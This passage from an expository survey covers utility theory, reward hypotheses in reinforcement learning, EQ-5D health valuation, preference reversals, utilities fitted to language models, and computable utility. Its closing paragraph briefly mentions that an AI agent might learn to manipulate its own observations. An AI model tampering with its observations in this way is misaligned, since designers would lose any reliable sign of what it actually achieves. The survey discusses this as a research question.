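To construct the ranking, we count *x* as at least as good as *y* when *x* is permissible in a choice between just those two. If this relation weren't transitive, there would be options where *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* as *z*, but *z* is better than *x*. In a choice among all three, *x* is wrong by dominance because *z* is available. If *y* were permissible, dominance would make *x* wrong in a choice between just *x* and *y*, but *x* is permissible there, so *y* is wrong. Similarly, if *z* were permissible, *y* would be wrong in a choice between just *y* and *z*, but *y* is permissible there, so *z* is wrong too. No option is permissible, so this is a moral dilemma, which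 the conditions exclude.

Nina's theory violates agent neutrality. If she and Omar each have to choose between a world where only Nina violates a right and one where only Omar does, Nina must choose the second and Omar the first. An absolute ban on violating rights leads to moral dilemmas if rights can conflict.

*Satisficing* theories, which permit any act that is good enough, violate dominance. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. If the available worlds are worth 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so choosing the world worth 80 is wrong. If they are worth 100, 80 and 60, the cut-off is 80, so choosing the world worth 80 is right, even though the world worth 100 is available and permissible in both cases.

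A theory that lets people sacrifice themselves can fail in the same way. Ted Sider proposed that an act is right if it maximises either everyone's total well-being or the total for everyone except the agent. If the options are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), with the agent's well-being listed first, the agent may choose (1, 1) or (0, 1) but not (1, 0). If (1, 1) is removed, the other two tie for the highest total, so both are right.

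Brown concludes that agent-relative theories recognise no single thing, "the good", that everyone ought to maximise, because many rankings fit such a theory equally well. One could try to bring Nina's theory back in by saying that she and Omar share a goal, just as two runners both aim to win. Brown represents this idea by ranking pairs of a world and a person. But Nina never chooses between a pair that contains her and one that contains Omar, so we could add 1,000 to all of Omar's numbers without changing anyone's duties.

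That seems right about "the good", but it does little to undermine the use of numbers. Two travellers can each use their own utilities to choose a holiday even if nobody can compare one traveller's numbers with the other's. Other philosophers deny that the duty requires relative value. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues against Brown that agent-neutral value is consistent with constraints like Nina's. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that even some theories opposed to consequentialism are agent-neutral.

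### The biggest slice of cake

What one may choose sometimes depends on the *menu*, the set of available options. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest may take any slice of cake except the biggest. She may take the medium or the small slice if there is also a big one, but only the small slice if the big one has gone. A function on slices would have to give the medium and small slices the same number in the first case and different numbers in the second.

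Dietrich and List keep the slices as they are and assign importance to their properties instead. Some properties, such as being vegetarian, depend only on the option, while others, such as being the biggest slice available, also depend on the menu. A theory specifies which properties matter in each context and how sets of them rank. For the guest, we can give −1 to a slice that is the biggest available and 0 to any other, which accounts for both of her choices.

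The same approach can make some cyclic judgements consistent. Suppose a doctor can either cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Assume the total benefits are 5, 10 and 15. Some people would prefer the second option to the first and the third to the second, because the total benefit is larger. But they would still prefer the first to the third, because letting someone die to prevent billions of trivial impairments seems disrespectful. We can represent all three judgements by subtracting 20 for disrespect from the third option when the alternative is the first. The third option is then worth 15 against the second and −5 against the first.

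### Can a function fit anything?

Relabelling the options removed the conflict in Maurice's preferences, but one might worry that it makes value functions empty, because Dietrich and List show that it works for almost any theory. If we label every option with its full context, we can assign 1 to every option the theory permits and 0 to the rest. This reproduces any set of verdicts, as long as the theory always permits at least one option.

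The same method works for any behaviour. A *history* is a complete record of what happens to an agent and what it does. We can assign 1 to the history the agent actually produces and 0 to every other. Someone who spends her life counting blades of grass then maximises a value function, and so does someone who decides everything by tossing a coin.

This objection succeeds against the bare claim that an agent maximises *some* function on complete histories. The claim has content only if we restrict the items that get numbers or the form of the function. Dietrich and List restrict the properties that may matter, leaving out artificial ones such as "being this option in this context". Broome similarly counts outcomes as different only if the difference could justify a preference.

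Brown's theorem also depends on a restriction of this kind. He assumes that every agent could face every finite set of worlds, which he admits is unrealistic. If we consider only choices people could really face, there may be no world that both Nina and Omar could bring about, and agent neutrality would then exclude nothing. The same difficulty arises with menus, because a complete description of a world includes which slices of cake were on offer.

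### Adding up rewards

Another restriction is that a history's value must be the sum of its steps' values. This is standard in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which an agent learns to collect as much numerical *reward* as it can. According to Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of such a reward.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out the conditions a ranking must meet for the hypothesis to be true. They apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to lotteries over finite histories, which gives every history *h* a utility *u*(*h*). We can then define the reward for a step as the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far, but this reward may depend on everything that happened earlier. A *Markov* reward, which depends only on the present step, requires a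 further axiom.

Write *t*·*h* for the history that begins with step *t* and continues with *h*. The extra axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, assigns each step a number *γ*(*t*) from 0 to 1. In effect, putting *t* in front of two histories multiplies the gap between their values by *γ*(*t*). To express this without assuming numbers for value, Bowling and colleagues compare two lotteries, which must be equally good for any *A* and *B*:

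- *t*·*A* with probability 1/(1 + *γ*(*t*)), and *B* otherwise;
- *t*·*B* with probability 1/(1 + *γ*(*t*)), and *A* otherwise.

If *γ*(*t*) is 1, both lotteries have even odds, and the agent doesn't mind which history the step delays.

They prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly when it has a utility function with

*u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*) · *u*(*h*),

where *r* is a Markov reward and the empty history gets 0. To derive the formula, let *A* be *h* and *B* the empty history. Equating the expected utilities of the two lotteries and multiplying by 1 + *γ*(*t*) gives *u*(*t*·*h*) = *u*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*) · *u*(*h*), so the reward for a step is its utility as a one-step history. For example, if a step has a reward of 2 and a *γ* of 1/2, it is worth 6 when followed by a history worth 8, and 4 when followed by one worth 4.

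The rewards are unique up to multiplication by a positive number. A step gets reward 0 exactly when it is as good as the empty history, which fixes a zero that lotteries alone would not.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, consider three possible additions to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, each stronger than the one before:

| Extra axiom | What it requires | Value of a history |
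|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The past never changes how possible futures rank | *r*(*t*) + *m*(*t*) · *u*(*h*), with *m*(*t*) above 0 |
| Additivity | The same holds when these futures are only some of the prizes in two larger lotteries | *r*(*t*) + *u*(*h*) |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter | *φ*(last state) − *φ*(first state) |

Path-obliviousness suits chess, where only the final result counts, but not figure skating, where the whole performance counts. Bowling and colleagues show that memorylessness is equivalent to their axiom if *γ* may be any positive number, and that additivity is equivalent to their axiom with *γ* equal to 1.

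Memorylessness still allows an early step to affect how much later ones are worth. Suppose a party is worth 3 and a quiet evening 1, but the party halves the value of whatever comes next. A hike the next day is worth 10 and a walk 8. The hike is better than the walk after either evening, as memorylessness requires. But the party followed by the hike is worth 3 + 5 = 8, while the quiet evening followed by the walk is worth 1 + 8 = 9. The first sequence is worth less even though each of its parts is worth more on its own, which additivity rules out.

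The view that declines make a life worse violates even memorylessness. If a life is worth its total score minus the size of every fall, then by themselves the future (5, 8) is worth 13 and the future (7, 6) is worth 12. But after a first period at 7, the life 7, 5, 8 is worth 18 and the life 7, 7, 6 is worth 19, so the ranking of the two futures reverses. No Markov reward on the scores can represent this view. But if the description of each step includes the previous score, the reward can be the present score minus any fall, and the value of a life is again the sum of its rewards. If each step included the whole past, a Markov reward could represent any utility function on histories.

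### Tasks that no reward expresses

Reinforcement learning usually describes steps by a small set of *states*, so the restriction matters in practice. A *policy* specifies the agent's action in each state. A Markov reward can pick out any single policy of this kind. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh do this by giving +1 for each action that follows the policy and −1 for any other.

A set of acceptable policies is harder to express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, in which the designer accepts exactly the policies that take different actions in the two states. For instance, an agent might visit two rooms in turn and press a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants red in one room and blue in the other, but doesn't care which room gets which colour.

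Let red and blue earn *a* and *b* in the first room, and *c* and *d* in the second. The acceptable policies earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c* per round, and the unacceptable ones *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Both pairs total *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. The problem is the same as with Kant's view of happiness: the value lies in the combination. The reward would work if the state also included the last button pressed.

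Abel and colleagues give a more natural task of the same kind, in which the agent may pick any direction on a grid but must keep moving in it. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

Another of their examples is less troubling. The designer accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can distinguish the two, but Bowling and colleagues object that the policies produce identical histories. If goals concern what happens, there is no reason to prefer either policy.

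Abel and colleagues test whether a reward can express a given task by writing the task as a set of linear equations and inequalities. A computer can solve these in polynomial time, and the solution gives a suitable reward if one exists. They applied the test to random sets of acceptable policies, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, some sets were impossible to express, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. A task may also need different rewards in different environments, so a designer may need to know which environment the agent will face.

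### Goals that break the axioms

Other goals conflict with von Neumann and Morgenstern's own axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a constraint on an average can violate independence. Suppose a taxi must earn as much as possible while keeping its expected safety score at 0 or above:

| | Expected earnings | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 5 | 0 |
| Plan B | 10 | −1 |
| Plan C | 0 | 1 |
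| Even chance of A or C | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Even chance of B or C | 5 | 0 |

Plan A is better than plan B, which breaks the constraint. But an even chance of B or C meets the constraint and earns more than an even chance of A or C. Mixing each plan with the same chance of C reverses their ranking, so no reward can represent this goal, however much of the past the state includes. One can defend the axiom by pointing out that the taxi would still carry out the unsafe plan B half the time.

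A strict priority for safety instead conflicts with the continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops that axiom and represents memoryless preferences by lists of numbers compared in lexicographic order. It also gives a condition under which the reward needs two numbers per step rather than one. With these rewards, the best policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with an ordinary reward, which isn't true under constraints like the taxi's.

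*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) allows the past to affect preferences directly. Its axioms require the agent to have a complete, transitive and continuous ranking in every period, and to agree with her later self once she learns what has happened. Under these conditions, she can still calculate values recursively, working back from the end, but the rule for combining the present with the future may depend on the whole history. The paper then looks for ways to reduce how much history she has to track, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that much of the interest in rewards has always come from how easy they are to compute with, rather than from how many goals they can express.

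## Eliciting the numbers from judgements

The theorems start from a ranking of every item in the domain, but in practice rankings have to come from asking people questions, and people can answer only a few before they get tired. Health economists have long dealt with this problem, because health services use the economists' numbers to decide which treatments to pay for.

One of their most widely used questionnaires is the EQ-5D. It describes a person's health in five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version, EQ-5D-5L, has five levels of severity for each dimension, from 1 for no problems to 5 for the worst. Each health state is therefore a five-digit profile, from 11111 to 55555, and there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states.

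A *value set* assigns a number to every profile, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. Multiplying a state's number by the years spent in it gives *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, compares a treatment's extra cost with the extra QALYs it provides (NICE, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, 2026).

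### Trading years for health

The numbers come mainly from a question called the *time trade-off*. An interviewer describes a state and asks the participant to imagine living in it for 10 years and then dying. The interviewer then varies the length of a shorter life in full health until the participant finds the two lives equally good. If 6 years in full health match 10 years in the state, the state is worth 6/10 = 0.6.

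This doesn't work for a state that seems worse than being dead, because even zero years would be better than 10 years in it. The recent studies therefore put 10 healthy years before the 10 years in the state. Suppose 10 years in full health followed by 10 in the state are as good as 6 years in full health. If *v* is the value of the state, 10 + 10*v* = 6, so *v* is −0.4. The lowest possible answer is zero years, which gives a value of −1.

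For states judged worse than death, British interviewers in the 1990s instead described 10 years that began in the state and ended in good health, and asked how many of those years would have to be healthy for the whole to be as good as dying at once. Five years of each gives 5*v* + 5 = 0, so the state's value, *v*, is −1. But someone who needs 9.75 healthy years to make up for three months in the state gives it a value of −39. To stop such answers from dominating the average, the researchers squeezed the negative values into the range from 0 to −1, which turned −1 into −0.5 and −39 into −0.975. This kept the values in order but changed the gaps between them, so a difference below zero no longer meant the same as an equal difference above it.

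### Filling in the states nobody valued

The newest UK numbers come from *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, by Rowen and colleagues (2026). They interviewed 1,200 adults between January and September 2023, nearly all by video call. Each participant valued 10 states, and the study covered 102 states in all, so Rowen and colleagues had to estimate the other 3,023 values with a statistical model.

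The simplest kind of model starts at 1 and subtracts an amount for the level of each dimension. Five dimensions, each with four levels below "no problems", require 20 amounts, and a regression finds the ones that best fit the participants' answers. These 20 amounts give a value for every profile.

The old British value set, which Paul Dolan published in 1997 for a version with three levels, shows how such a sum works. Take somebody with some problems in her usual activities (−0.036), some pain (−0.123) and extreme anxiety or depression (−0.236). Dolan's model also subtracts 0.081 for any departure from full health and 0.269 if any dimension is at the extreme level. Her state is worth

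1 − 0.081 − 0.036 − 0.123 − 0.236 − 0.269 = 0.255.

If her anxiety improves to the middle level (−0.071), the 0.269 is no longer subtracted either, and the value of her state rises by 0.434 to 0.689. But if she also has extreme pain that doesn't improve, the same improvement in anxiety adds only 0.165. The 0.269 is a crude interaction term. It applies to 211 of the 243 states in the old version (Biz, Alava and Wailoo, 2026, *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*), and 210 of those are worth less than 0.5.

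Rowen and colleagues chose a *random-effects Tobit model*. The random effects allow for some participants giving consistently lower values than others. A Tobit model allows for the possibility that participants who answered at the limit of the scale, such as −1, may have given a more extreme value if the scale had let them. They also left out answers that participants said they would reconsider.

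Combining the answers of 1,200 people requires assuming that the distance between being dead and full health is the same for everyone, whether or not they dread death. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, defend comparisons between people with the principle that two people with the same circumstances and preferences are equally well off. That is plausible, but it doesn't directly show how to compare people whose preferences differ, and differing preferences are the reason for interviewing so many people.

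A regression also needs items that share a few features. Most of what people value doesn't come in five levels, and much of it never comes up in a question or a choice. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not having a scorpion in one's bedroom. We can still predict that nearly everyone values this, because we know what scorpions do and that people care about their health. The paper proposes inferring missing values from what people value more fundamentally and what they believe about causes. If flu is worth −10 to Miriam and she thinks a vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%, being vaccinated is worth 0.15 · 10 = 1.5 to her. A list of utilities alone wouldn't support this inference, since it doesn't show that she wants the vaccine to avoid flu.

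### How the British numbers changed

Between the two British sets, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) produced one for England, based partly on choices between pairs of states. An official review criticised the conduct of some interviews and the handling of inconsistent answers, and NICE kept using the 1997 values until it adopted the later British set on 27 August 2026.

| | UK, 1997 | England, 2017 | UK, 2026 |
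|---|---|---|---|
| Levels per dimension | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Participants | about 3,000 | 996 | 1,200 |
| Questions | time trade-off | time trade-off and paired choices | time trade-off |
| Value of the worst state | −0.594 | −0.285 | −0.567 |

The two UK value sets have almost the same range, but the average value over all health states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. Anxiety or depression and usual activities now count for relatively more. Mobility and self-care count for less, according to OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, and pain still counts for most.

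These changes affect which medicines look worth buying. Suppose the old set values two states at 0.3 and 0.7, and the new one at 0.5 and 0.8. The value of an extra year of life in the worse state rises from 0.3 QALYs to 0.5, but the value of moving someone from the worse state to the better one for a year falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 of NICE's past decisions. In the 17 about cancer, where longer life is usually the main benefit, the cost per QALY fell by 11% on average. In the 11 about non-cancer treatments that improve life without extending it, the cost per QALY rose by 61%.

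The two sets differ in the order of some pairs of states as well as in the size of the gaps. The British public may now care about different things, but the levels, the questions and the statistical model also changed, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

*EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) removed one source of difference by applying both five-level sets to the same 7,169 people's questionnaires. The averages were nearly identical, at 0.891 with the new UK set and 0.885 with the English one. Among people who said their health was very bad, however, the average was 0.243 with the UK set and 0.313 with the English one, mainly because the UK set subtracts more for severe pain. Cheng and colleagues point out that no external standard could show which set is more accurate.

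### Four ways to ask

The time trade-off is one of four common methods:

| Method | Question | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | What chance of full health, with death otherwise, is as good as this state for certain? | people value gambles by expected utility |
| Time trade-off | How many years in full health are as good as 10 years in this state? | every year counts the same |
| Rating scale | Where does this state belong on a line from 0 to 100? | equal distances on the line are equal differences in value |
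| Paired comparison | Which of these two states is better? | the closer two states are, the more the answers vary |

The standard gamble is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method with full health and death as the gamble's two outcomes. The time trade-off needs no probabilities, but it assumes every year is worth the same, and many people care more about the next few years than about later ones.

The time trade-off and the standard gamble can give different numbers even if somebody answers both questions perfectly. Suppose a state is worth 0.6 of full health to a woman at any moment. She cares less about each further year, so that *n* years are worth √*n* times as much as one. Ten years in the state are then worth 0.6 · √10 = √3.6, the same as 3.6 healthy years, so the time trade-off gives the state 0.36. She is also cautious, and weighs a chance *p* of something better by *p*², as in Buchak's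 theory. In the standard gamble she needs *p*² = 0.6, so her answer is about 0.77. An interviewer who knew how she weighs years and risks could work back to 0.6 from either answer, but the interviewer knows only the answer.

In most comparisons, standard gambles give higher numbers than time trade-offs, and rating scales give the lowest. The economist Han Bleichrodt argued in 2002 that caution about risking death raises the gamble's values, whereas some distortions in the time trade-off raise its values and others lower them, so they partly cancel. That is a reason to prefer the time trade-off, although it assumes that the distortions are about the same size.

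Rating scales avoid both assumptions, but people don't have to give anything up when they use them. The EQ-5D questionnaire includes one, on which people mark their own health from 0 to 100. In the English survey that Cheng and colleagues analysed, the average mark was 79, while the average value from the UK value set was 0.89. The two aren't strictly comparable, because 0 on the rating scale means the worst health imaginable, not being dead. If some states are worse than death, rescaling the marks so that 0 means "dead" would lower them and widen the gap.

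The answers also depend on whose health the question is about. In the interviews behind value sets, participants consider their own lives, and the new value set tends to favour extending life. OHE reports that when researchers instead ask how the health service should treat people at the end of life, many participants would rather improve the remaining time than extend it. Both answers can be sincere, because what people want for themselves can differ from what they think is fair to others, but a health service has to decide which it is trying to measure.

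Ohnesorge, in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, takes a stricter view of what measurement requires. Measuring temperature on an interval scale was justified because differences between temperatures stayed stable under controlled conditions and agreed across instruments. He thinks nobody has shown this for well-being. On the evidence above, health values also fail this test, at least for severe states. They may still be useful for decisions, because a health service must compare treatments somehow, but a difference of a few hundredths shouldn't carry much weight.

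### From choices to numbers

A paired comparison reveals only which item somebody picks, so it isn't obvious how it could give the size of a gap. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way in 1927, which uses the fact that people don't always pick the same item. In his *random-utility model*, the value of an item *x* varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean *μ*(*x*) and variance *σ*²(*x*). People choose whichever item has the higher value at that moment. If the variations are independent, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

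*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 84% of the time, and the variance for each drink is 1/2, so the square root of the sum of two variances is 1. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84, the gap between the means is 1, and we can put coffee at 0 and tea at 1. If she also picks cocoa over tea 84% of the time, cocoa gets 2, and the model predicts that she will pick cocoa over coffee about 98% of the time, because Φ(2) is about 0.98. The method has the advantage of being testable, since these numbers would be wrong if she picked cocoa over coffee only 85% of the time.

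The unit of this scale is the amount of variation. If the same person answered more carefully, so that the square root fell to 1/2, she would pick tea over coffee 98% of the time. She would like the drinks as much as before, but anyone who still assumed a square root of 1 would conclude that the gap had doubled. If she always picks tea, the best-fitting gap is infinite.

Pooling many people's answers, as researchers usually do with health states, creates a further difficulty. If 84 out of 100 people prefer tea, each of the 84 may prefer it only slightly but choose it every time. The number then measures how widely people agree, not how much better they think tea is.

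Choices between health states also don't set a zero point unless being dead is one of the options. Devlin and colleagues therefore gave each participant seven paired choices as well as ten time trade-offs, and fitted one model with 20 parameters to both sets of answers. *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway* (Garratt, Stavem and colleagues, 2024) also combined the two kinds of question.

### Preference reversals

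The methods above give different numbers, but one could hope that they at least agree on which item is better. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that they may not. They asked 173 students to choose between two gambles in each of six pairs. One pair was:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

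The safe bet and the long shot are both worth about $3.95 on average. Later the students saw each gamble by itself and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. 73% of the students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, was much rarer.

No value function fits this pattern. Suppose a student prefers the safe bet to the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.90 and the long shot at $6. If each price is exactly as good to her as the gamble, the long shot must be better than the safe bet, because $6 is better than $3.90. A value function would then have to give each bet a higher number than the other.

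The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' methods were to blame, and repeated the experiment in 1979 with more controls. When people chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time without real payoffs and 70% of the time with them. When they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only 11% of the time without real payoffs and 13% with them.

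To encourage honest prices, Grether and Plott drew a random offer and let participants sell if it was at least as high as the price they had named. Other economists objected that this scheme is guaranteed to make honest pricing the best strategy only for people who satisfy the independence axiom, which Allais's choices violate. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman avoided the problem with a different payment scheme, and also asked people to choose between each gamble and a fixed sum of money. This let them separate cyclic choices from misleading prices. Only about a tenth of the reversals came from cycles. In about two thirds, people had priced the long shot above the fixed sum but chosen the sum over the long shot.

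Slovic concluded that people often *construct* a preference while answering. On this view, they have no number in mind for such a gamble until somebody asks. People asked for a price in dollars focus on the $16, and people asked which gamble to play focus on the chance of winning.

The rival view is that people have stable preferences but make mistakes in reporting them. Mistakes in pricing would be lopsided, because nobody would ask more than $4 for the safe bet, while a careless price for the long shot could be anything up to $16. If so, practice should reduce the mistakes. In 1996 James Cox and Grether found that the lopsided pattern largely disappeared after people had repeatedly priced the gambles in an auction. Plott interpreted such results as people *discovering* what they had preferred all along.

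But auctions may also shape people's preferences. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported in 2003 that bidders in repeated auctions moved their bids towards the prices they had just seen, even though other people's bids were no evidence of how much they would enjoy the item. The prices that bidders settle on could therefore reflect the earlier prices in the auction as much as the value each bidder places on the item.

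The remedy depends on which view is right. If the errors are random, asking more people more often will average them out. If people construct their answers, a larger sample only gives a more precise answer to one particular question. Each view is probably right about some items. People have had years to find out whether they prefer tea to coffee, but few participants in a time trade-off have lived in the states they value, and they can't practise, so their answers seem likely to be partly constructed. Adler and Decancq suggest "laundering" preferences by asking what people would prefer if they were consistent and well informed. This would remove the reversals, but a person could become consistent by keeping either her choice or her price, and consistency alone doesn't determine which she should keep.

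### Fitting utilities to language models

Researchers have applied the same methods to language models, which can answer thousands of questions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, counted how often the model picked each outcome, and fitted Thurstone's model to the results.

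A single utility function fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

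They also calculated exchange rates, and reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get these rates, they fitted the curve *a* · ln(*N*) + *b* to the utility of *N* lives in each country. If two countries have the same *a*, the rate is *e* raised to the difference in *b* divided by *a*. When a model's utilities change little with the number of lives, *a* is small, so even a slight preference between countries produces a huge rate. The ten-to-one figure may therefore reflect insensitivity to the number of lives as much as a low regard for Americans.

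Later tests had mixed results. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the general principles that models state with their choices in specific scenarios, and found that small changes to the prompt often changed the choice. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models in four domains, including animals and public policy. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, but the paper reports a gap between them and the models' behaviour in further experiments.

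Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to judge how much a described person would pay for various items, instead of asking for choices. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, she should be indifferent between keeping the second and paying $10 to swap it for the first. The models' answers departed so far from this pattern that Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them.

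These results are compatible, because predicting choices mostly requires getting the order right. Many pairs in a list of varied outcomes are far apart, so even a utility function with badly wrong gaps between utilities will predict most of the choices. Ford and colleagues' test depends on the gaps, but it concerns a model's judgements about somebody else, so it doesn't directly test the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. It still suggests that a high rate of correct predictions is weak evidence for an exchange rate, which also depends on the gaps.

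## Computing the numbers and revising the descriptions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows only that suitable numbers exist. Using them also requires a way to calculate them.

A function is *computable* if some program returns its value for every input after finitely many steps. Real numbers can have infinitely many digits, so the program works with approximations. It can read the input to any accuracy it needs, and it must return the value to any accuracy we choose. The definition sets no limit on time or memory, so a computable function can still take far too long to compute in practice.

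### Calculating utilities from preferences

Bangkok's utility was the chance of Cardiff that made a lottery exactly as good as Bangkok. The usual proof shows that exactly one such chance exists, but not how to calculate it. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, gives conditions under which a program can calculate it, even with infinitely many outcomes.

The ranking must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and two further conditions. First, it must be continuous: if one lottery is better than another, it stays better after any small enough change to its prizes or probabilities. Second, for every *simple* lottery (one with finitely many prizes from a fixed list and fractions as probabilities), there must be a program that lists everything better than it and another that lists everything worse.

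Suppose Bangkok is worth exactly 3/4. Sooner or later, it appears on the list of things better than a 0.7 chance of Cardiff and on the list of things worse than a 0.8 chance, so its value is between 0.7 and 0.8. Repeating this with closer and closer bounds, such as 0.74 and 0.76, gives the value to any accuracy. But the program can't check whether Bangkok is exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. If it is, Bangkok is on neither of the lists for 3/4, and a program that waits for it to appear will run forever.

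Lopez-Wild proves that a ranking of this kind has a computable utility function, unique up to a computable choice of zero and unit. The proof also shows how an observer with access to an agent's preferences could calculate the agent's utilities.

Unlike the classical theorem, the new one excludes utilities that jump, because every computable function on the real numbers is continuous. A sprinter who cares only about running in under 10 seconds can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. But if her time is exactly 10 seconds, no approximation rules out a time slightly below 10, so the program can never determine which number to return.

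The converse of the classical theorem is also true, so anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms. Lopez-Wild proves a computable converse only for *computably compact* sets of outcomes. Roughly, this means that when a list of regions covers the whole set, a program can find how far down the list to go before the regions so far cover it. The numbers from 0 to 1 have this property, but the whole number line doesn't. It is unknown whether the computable converse holds without this restriction, and Lopez-Wild leaves open whether Savage's theorem has a computable version.

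### Valuing events instead of worlds

Requiring a utility function to be computable causes further problems if its inputs are complete worlds. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) criticises a view he calls *reductive utility*. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a rational agent has a computable utility function on worlds.

One problem is that people care about things like beauty and consciousness, while a physical description includes only things like particles. The utility function would therefore have to contain a method for recognising beauty in an arrangement of particles, though people value beautiful things without having such a method.

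Some simple preferences also aren't computable. Suppose a history is worth 1 if somebody ever pushes a certain button and 0 if nobody does. We can write an endless history as a string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the push and a 0 for every other day. A program that reads the string can stop as soon as it finds a 1. If it finds only zeros, it can never stop, because the push might come the next day.

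Demski proposes assigning values directly to events, as in Jeffrey's theory, where the domain needn't contain complete worlds. The agent then only has to know how likely a push is, given what has happened so far. Suppose she starts with a probability of 1/2 that nobody ever pushes the button, 1/4 that the push comes on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Before the first day, the future is worth 1/2 to her. After one day without a push it is worth 1/3, after two days 1/5, and after *n* days 1/(2ⁿ + 1). These numbers are easy to calculate, although the function on complete histories isn't computable.

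Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI agents, replied that this example is unusually convenient. Suppose instead that somebody tosses coins to write a random program, and a machine pushes the button on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. We can calculate the probability of a push by any given day if we run all the programs that could halt by then. But the probability that the button is ever pushed is *Chaitin's constant*, the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute. Valuing events directly doesn't help here, because the agent can't calculate the value of a push either.

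Demski would let her estimate it. He prefers a framework called *logical induction*, which allows any expectations that aren't too easy to exploit with bets, even about questions no program can settle. He admits that if waiting has some benefit, such an agent might put off pushing the button forever, always believing she will push it later.

Kosoy also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions. We could replace "ever" with "within a billion years", or make a push worth less the later it comes, and either change makes the function computable. But someone who doesn't mind when the push comes would be giving up part of what she values to make the calculation possible.

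Kosoy agrees with Demski that a utility function on physical worlds causes problems when physics changes, but thinks Demski's proposal only hints at a solution, because it doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how their values should change with new observations, and doesn't prove that the agent will behave well. Kosoy's own theory, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, keeps utility functions but restricts what the agent can value. Jeffrey's averaging rule partly answers the complaint about observations, since it determines how the value of "picnic" changes when the forecast does, but it doesn't give a value to a proposition that the agent has just learned to express.

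Demski later wrote that he had combined several points that could have stood separately. People think in terms of events, and that is a reason to define beliefs and values on events whether or not one also wants to allow uncomputable preferences. This seems the better argument, and Chaitin's constant doesn't affect it.

### Translating values into a new vocabulary

Suppose an agent wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum theory in which atoms aren't basic objects. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asks what value the agent should assign to a state described in the new terms. Assigning values only to what the agent observes would avoid the question, because descriptions of observations stay the same when the theory changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care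 about the room, and the agent might learn to manipulate its observations.

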